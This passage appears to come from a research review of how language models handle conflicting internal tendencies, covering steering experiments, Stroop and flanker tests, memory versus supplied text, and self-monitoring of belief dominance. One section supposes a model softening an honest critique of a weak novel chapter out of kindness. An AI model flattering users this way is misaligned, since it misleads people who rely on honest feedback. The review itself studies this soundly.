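On this measure, Gemma 3 27B's median difference was 0.45 in favour of the true answer for factual questions with no false statement in the prompt. The difference was 0.34 when the prompt mentioned the false answer in a neutral sentence, but −0.35, favouring the false answer, when the prompt asserted it. It was lower when the prompt attributed the false claim to an encyclopedia (−0.40) than when it attributed the claim to an anonymous Reddit post (−0.22). Llama 3.3 70B's results shifted in the same directions but continued to favour the true answer.

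To test whether dominance affects the final answer, the researchers took activations that encoded the answer the model had not chosen and added them at regular intervals as it reasoned. This moved the scores of the two final answers in the intended direction in 66.7 to 85.4 percent of cases, depending on the model and task, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. A shift of any size counted, so the models may have changed their answers less often than this. Adding activations for "New York" might also make those words more likely without changing anything that resembles a belief.

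For the self-monitoring test, the researchers divided dominance into low, medium and high. They gave each model 30 labelled questions without explaining what the labels meant, then asked it to label others. Chance accuracy was 33 percent. On factual questions, Gemma labelled 42 to 48 percent correctly and Llama 46 to 54 percent. On questions about what a pronoun refers to, Gemma labelled 39 to 43 percent correctly, while Llama was not significantly above chance.

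Text alone could explain some of this success. The prompts showed whether a claim came from an encyclopedia or from Reddit, for instance, and the source was related to dominance. The researchers therefore added activations that encoded the false answer while the model read the question, without changing the words. These are the shares of low and high labels on factual questions:

| Model | Answer being rated | Low, before and after | High, before and after |
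|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | False | 54% → 20% | 17% → 47% |
| Gemma | True | 48% → 58% | 35% → 23% |
| Llama | False | 64% → 40% | 7% → 24% |
| Llama | True | 23% → 73% | 36% → 5% |

Both models rated the false answer as more dominant and the true answer as less dominant. For pronouns, the pattern was less consistent in Gemma, and Llama showed no effect. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues argue that a model relying on patterns in the text would have given the same labels, because the text had not changed.

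This argument has a gap because a language model also processes text through its activations, so the added activations may have had the same effect as another mention of New York in the prompt. A model that had learned to give high labels when the false answer was prominent in the text would then also change its labels. The noise test on the foraging robot has the same weakness if the noise reaches the part that measures blur.

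Adding activations for a third city would be a useful control, because it should affect the labels for Paris and New York only as far as it changes their dominance. The researchers could measure dominance again after each change to the activations. The case for self-monitoring would be much stronger if the labels matched the new measurements on individual questions, including those where the added activations barely changed dominance.

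## How do language models behave when their internal tendencies conflict?

A language model can hold two competing answers in its activations at once, as the measurements of belief dominance showed, but it has to settle on what to write. The competing tendencies may be:

- **A habit and an instruction.** Training has made one response almost automatic, and the prompt asks for another. For example, a picture shows the word "BLUE" in red ink, and the prompt is "Name the colour of the ink."
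- **A remembered fact and the text supplied.** For example: "The capital of France is Lyon. What is the capital of France?"
- **Two trained values.** For example, someone pastes in a weak chapter of a novel and writes, "I've just sent this to twenty publishers. Is it any good?" Training has favoured both honesty and kindness, and here they pull apart.

When a language model's internal tendencies conflict, the stronger one may simply win, as the more active of two response units does. The model may also represent the conflict as a signal separate from either answer. It may make no use of that signal, or the signal may change later processing, for instance by strengthening the influence of the instruction, as in Botvinick and colleagues' theory. The model's answer alone rarely shows which of these happened.

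### Naming ink in longer and longer lists

*Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention* (PNAS Nexus, 2026; early abstract with the *Supplementary Materials* of Patel, Wang and Fan, 2025) reports the best-known test of habit against instruction. In this version of the Stroop task, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet saw pictures of 1 to 40 words and had to either read the words or name their colours. Some lists contained colour words in matching ink, mismatched ink or a mixture of the two, while others contained office words or strings of the letter X (Dolan, 2026, *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*).

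When shown five colour words printed in mismatched colours, GPT-4o named 91 percent of the colours correctly. The PNAS Nexus press release, *AI fails classic attention test*, gives 57 percent for 10 words and 15 percent for 40. It also reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was stable up to 20 words, then fell to 24 percent at 40. Dolan's figures are lower, at 1 percent for GPT-4o with both 20 and 40 words and 10 percent for Claude with 40. Neither account explains the difference, but both describe accuracy collapsing as the models went back to reading the words.

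Accuracy stayed high on long lists of matching words, but this is a weak control because a model can read the word "RED" in red ink and answer correctly without identifying the ink colour. The strings of X are a better control, and the models named their colours almost perfectly, so an inability to see the colours does not explain the failures.

Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw* reproduces the published abstract, which concludes that the models fail to increase control as interference rises. Alternatively, early errors may cause later ones. A model writes its answers one at a time, and each answer becomes part of the text it continues from. Once it reads a word instead of naming its colour, it has an example of that error to copy, and a longer list gives it more chances to make the first error. An experimenter could test this by supplying the correct colours for the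 first 39 words and scoring only the fortieth. High accuracy on that word would mean that earlier errors had been spreading.

In one conversation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet received a picture of ten colour words printed in mismatched colours, without any instructions. It identified the Stroop task and listed how the words and colours were related, but got only seven of the ten right. A model can therefore describe a conflict without resolving it reliably, although a single conversation is weak evidence.

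PNAS Nexus reports similar results for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5, all released in 2025. The published abstract calls the limitation fundamental, but Patel told Dolan that more training data would probably let models handle longer lists. He added that models that run code tend to solve the task perfectly, but he considers this a way of avoiding the conflict, much as a person might blur their vision to keep from reading.

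Interference also builds up in tasks without colours. *Unable to Forget* (2025) found that language models' accuracy at retrieving information from their input fell steadily towards zero as interference increased.

### Text-only tests

In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran 13 psychological tasks on 54 open-weight models with 0.36 billion to 141 billion parameters. Their Stroop task gives each word a written colour label in place of coloured ink, and the model must report the label and ignore the word.

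de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, used the flanker task instead. The model sees a row of letters such as "B B C B B" and must respond only to the middle one. In the conflict condition, the outer letters call for the opposite response. They also compared two models with versions that write out their reasoning before answering.

| Test | Who took it | Accuracy without conflict | Accuracy with conflict |
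|---|---|---|---|
| Stroop | 54 models, average | 92.6% | 55.5% |
| Stroop | People | 97.6% | 92.5% |
| Flanker | Llama 3.1 8B | 94.4% | 47.1% |
| Flanker | Llama 3.1 8B, with reasoning | 97.7% | 91.0% |
| Flanker | Qwen 32B | 91.7% | 63.8% |
| Flanker | Qwen 32B, with reasoning | 99.4% | 98.5% |

In the Stroop task, the models answered with the written word instead of its color on 37.6 percent of conflict trials. These answers made up more than four-fifths of their errors on those trials, so most failures came from the habit of reading the word rather than from general confusion. The human and model figures are less comparable than they appear in the table, because the human figures come from an earlier study with real ink and time pressure.

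The models also differed from one another, which the average does not show. Among the nine with at least 27 billion parameters, conflict raised the error rate by only 4.3 percentage points more than it did in people, and the 95 percent interval for that gap includes zero. Only three of the nine showed more interference than people. However, Hou and colleagues found no reliable trend with size across all the models, so scale may not be the reason.

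Their flanker results show how an average can understate interference. Across all 54 models, conflict raised errors by 12.5 percentage points, compared with 5.9 in people. But many models were close to guessing even when the letters or arrows agreed, so conflict could not make them much worse. Among the 18 models that did better than chance without conflict, conflict raised errors by about 32 points more than it did in people.

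Reasoning almost removed the flanker effect in de Langis and colleagues' experiment, but the models reasoned for equally long on trials with and without conflict, often for hundreds or thousands of tokens. If a conflict signal had triggered the extra reasoning, the models should have reasoned longer on the conflict trials. They seem instead to have applied the same lengthy procedure to every row of letters.

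Even when models without reasoning answered correctly, they gave the correct answer a lower probability than on trials without conflict. Like a Stroop effect, this is evidence that the tendencies conflicted, but not that the models monitored the conflict.

A model can do poorly on a test of control even when no habit is interfering. De Langis and colleagues also gave models a card-sorting task, in which the model has to infer a sorting rule from feedback and notice when the rule changes. With the instructions normally given to people, eight models sorted between 12 and 41 percent of the cards correctly, compared with 77 percent for healthy adults. With added advice, the best result was 52 percent. Yet the models seldom kept applying an old rule after it had changed. They mostly failed to learn a rule in the first place, so they had no habit to overcome.

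In CogBattery's betting task, 37 of the 54 models always placed the same bet on their answers. One of them, Gemma 3 27B, always bet low even though it was right 86.7 percent of the time. When Hou and colleagues relabelled the bets as A and B and then swapped the labels, 30 of 51 models chose the same letter at least 90 percent of the time, so their preference for a letter overrode the size of the bet.

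The models may still have had the information they needed to bet well. On a separate set of two-choice questions, the probabilities that 41 models assigned to their answer tokens separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.57 for the confidence ratings they gave in words. Hou and colleagues note that neither result shows that the models use confidence to control their behaviour.

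### Old words with new meanings

Accuracy misses conflicts in which the instructed answer wins but loses ground. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, measured this loss in 11 open-weight models. In one prompt, a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest" and then asks for a word related to "doctor". The instructed answer is "forest", and the habitual one is "hospital". A control prompt gives the same definition to a word with weaker associations, such as "class". The preference for the instructed answer is:

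S = ln P(forest) − ln P(hospital)

Interference is the value of S in the control prompt minus its value in the conflict prompt. For one Gemma model, S was 16.78 in the control prompt, which used "class", and 8.03 in the conflict prompt, which used "doctor", so interference was 8.75. The model gave "forest" about 19 million times the probability of "hospital" in the control prompt and about 3,000 times in the conflict prompt. Because "forest" was more likely in both, a test that recorded only the answer would have missed the conflict.

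Average interference was positive in all 11 models, ranging from 1.31 to 2.71. Wang measured the strength of each habit by asking for a related word without redefining anything. Stronger habits predicted more interference when a word was given an arbitrary, technical or alternative meaning, but not when it was redefined as its opposite, as when "small" means "big". This pattern fits a contest between two tendencies, each weighted by its strength.

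Wang also looked for the activations that could restore the instructed answer's lead, using the opposites and five small models. He copied activations from the control prompt into the conflict prompt at three places: the redefined word, its new meaning, and the point where the question repeats the word. This recovered 92 to 106 percent of the lost lead. When the activations for the new meaning came from a different item, recovery fell in every case. The habitual answer still became less likely, but the instructed one lost too much support. Following the new definition therefore depends on keeping the new meaning active, not just on suppressing the old one.

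### Memory against the text supplied

By 2024, researchers had begun to look inside models to see how they choose between memory and context. *That's Deprecated!* (Bae, Churchwell and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 study in which Tighidet and colleagues used simple classifiers on a model's activations to predict which source it would rely on. The middle layers were especially informative. Another early method, SpARE, breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time, and adjusts the ones that govern the choice of source. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) reports that SpARE improved control over that choice by 10 percent compared with similar methods.

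Bae and colleagues extended this work to computer code. They recorded a model's solution to a programming problem, then told the model that a function in the solution was deprecated, meaning that programmers should no longer use it. Three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters usually kept the old function. As in the earlier work, the models tended to follow the stronger source. On factual questions, they mostly relied on memory for capital cities but followed the prompt for Olympic winners, which they had probably seen less often in training.

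Bae and colleagues then trained classifiers on activations at the first token of the answer. A classifier trained on factual questions and tested on code reached 80.65 percent accuracy at its best layer in the largest model, but accuracy at most layers was close to the 50 percent expected by chance. The classifier predicts whether the answer will follow memory or the prompt, which the researchers call detecting a knowledge conflict. Because every prompt contains a conflict, the results cannot show whether the model distinguishes conflict from agreement.

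A better test would compare prompts with and without a conflict that lead to the same answer. For example, a model might answer "Paris" both after reading that the capital of France is Paris and after reading that it is Lyon, though only the second prompt contains a conflict. If a classifier could distinguish the two cases on new questions without relying only on signs of a false or surprising statement, the model would be representing the conflict separately from its choice.

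Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, changed the choice directly. They built a steering direction, v, much as the Google DeepMind researchers did for confidence. They averaged a model's activations at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything, and subtracted the average for questions with a contradictory passage from the average for the same questions alone.

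Adding v on new conflict prompts pushes the model towards memory, and subtracting it pushes the model towards the passage. These are the results on NQ-Swap, a set of questions with altered passages:

| Model | Answers from memory, before and after a push towards memory | Answers from the passage, before and after a push towards the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.7% → 56.8% | 49.4% → 55.5% |
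| Qwen3 8B | 46.5% → 54.6% | 36.7% → 56.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32.8% → 80.9% | 52.6% → 65.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 42.2% → 59.0% | 45.8% → 60.2% |

A control direction from a random split had almost no effect. The single direction beat SpARE in six of the eight comparisons, and it helped models use supplied information better in harder tasks involving retrieved documents, long conversations and explicit rules.

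The direction v might reflect only the presence of a passage. To check this, Lou and colleagues built other directions from passages that were irrelevant or agreed with the model's memory, and found that directions built from contradictory passages had the strongest effects. Even so, v seems to control how much the model relies on the passage or on its memory. A conflict signal would be high whenever the two strongly supported different answers, whichever answer the model chose.

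Steering works better in some cases than in others. *MemToC* (2026) applied the SpARE steering method to conflicts between a model's memory and the output of a software tool. In cases where a Gemma model had kept to its memory, steering it towards the tool raised the share of answers that followed the tool from 3 to 28 percent. Steering towards memory raised the share of remembered answers by at most 5 percentage points in either of the two models tested.

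A control that shifts a model between supplied text and its own memory would not resolve conflicts well by itself, even if it worked perfectly. Suppose the supplied text is wrong in half of all conflicts and the model's memory is right in those cases. A fixed shift towards memory would correct those answers but make the model answer wrongly in the other half. The shift has to depend on which source is more reliable, as the weight on planning does in Daw and colleagues' account of habit and planning.

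### Honesty against kindness

A conflict between values is harder to score because there may be no correct answer. An experimenter can still use Wang's method of changing one side of the conflict and keeping the rest the same. In one version of the prompt about the novel, the person asking wrote the weak chapter. In another, the writer is a stranger who will never see the reply, so honesty hurts nobody. If a model calls the chapter weak in 90 percent of replies about the stranger and 50 percent of replies to the writer, the 40-point difference measures how much kindness reduced the model's honesty.

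That number would describe the model's priorities but would not show that it had detected a conflict. Training might have taught it to soften any criticism addressed to an author, just as a fixed rule can decide a robot's choice between heat and charge. Written reasoning that mentions both values would not show it either, since the model can recognise the dilemma from the prompt. Compromises are also hard to interpret from replies alone. "The dialogue is lively, but the plot needs work" may be an honest and kind answer, or a way of avoiding the question.

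### More control after a conflict

Botvinick and colleagues proposed that conflict raises control. If so, a mismatched Stroop word should be easier right after another mismatched word. People usually show this effect, called conflict adaptation.

Hu (2025), in *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, tested 13 open models that accept images. Each picture contained two colour words, which never shared a colour, and the model had to name their ink colours in order. When the second word named a different colour from its ink, twelve models gave the correct second colour a higher probability if the first word was mismatched too. The exception, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, named every colour correctly, so the task was probably too easy for it to show a difference.

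This seems to contradict the claim that models do not increase control under interference, but there is a simpler explanation for both results. The first answer can serve as an example to copy, and a mismatched word provides a clearer example. Answering "red" to the word "BLUE" in red ink shows that the task is to name the ink, whereas the same answer to "RED" in red ink could also come from reading the word. Hu acknowledges that conflict may help the models understand the task. The same explanation would account for the PNAS Nexus report that models did even worse on mismatched words in mixed lists, where the answers to matching words also fit the wrong rule, reading the word.

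Telling a model which cue to ignore does not necessarily help. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) asked models "What color is the word in this image?" and most gave the colour that the word named rather than the colour it was shown in. Telling them to ignore the word's meaning lowered their accuracy, possibly because the instruction drew attention to it.

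Hu also looked for a conflict signal inside one model, InternVL 3.5 4B. He found a group of features that were more active on a mismatched word when the word before it was also mismatched. Setting these features to zero raised errors on mismatched words from 17.5 to 59.2 percent after a matching word and from 2.5 to 20.8 percent after a mismatched one. Performance on matching words barely changed.

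The features clearly matter for naming mismatched colours, but they do not appear to produce the adaptation. If they did, removing them should have made the model perform about equally badly after matching and mismatched words. Instead, the gap between the two conditions grew from 15 to 38 percentage points, although the ratio of the odds of an error shrank slightly, from about 8 to 5.5. The model's good performance on matching words does not prove that the damage was specific to conflict, because a model that could no longer name colours could still answer correctly by reading the words. After the features were removed, the model sometimes wrote "ink" instead of the second colour, which suggests a broader malfunction.

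A neutral first word would help show whether models do better on the second word because the first contained a conflict or because its answer made the task clear. If the first word is "TABLE" in red ink, the answer "red" shows that the task is to name the ink colour, but the word doesn't name a competing colour. If models did better after "BLUE" in red ink than after "TABLE" in red ink, the conflict would be the more likely cause.

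The experimenter could then look for activity that distinguishes the two first words and transplant it from the "BLUE" trial into the "TABLE" trial, leaving the picture and the first answer unchanged. If this made the model better at ignoring the second word, and matched activity from another neutral trial did not, a conflict signal would be changing later processing. If the activity reliably marked conflict but transplanting it had no effect, the model would be representing conflict without using it. If mismatched first words gave no advantage over neutral ones, and no such activity could be found, there would be little reason to think that anything more than the strength of the two responses decides the answer.
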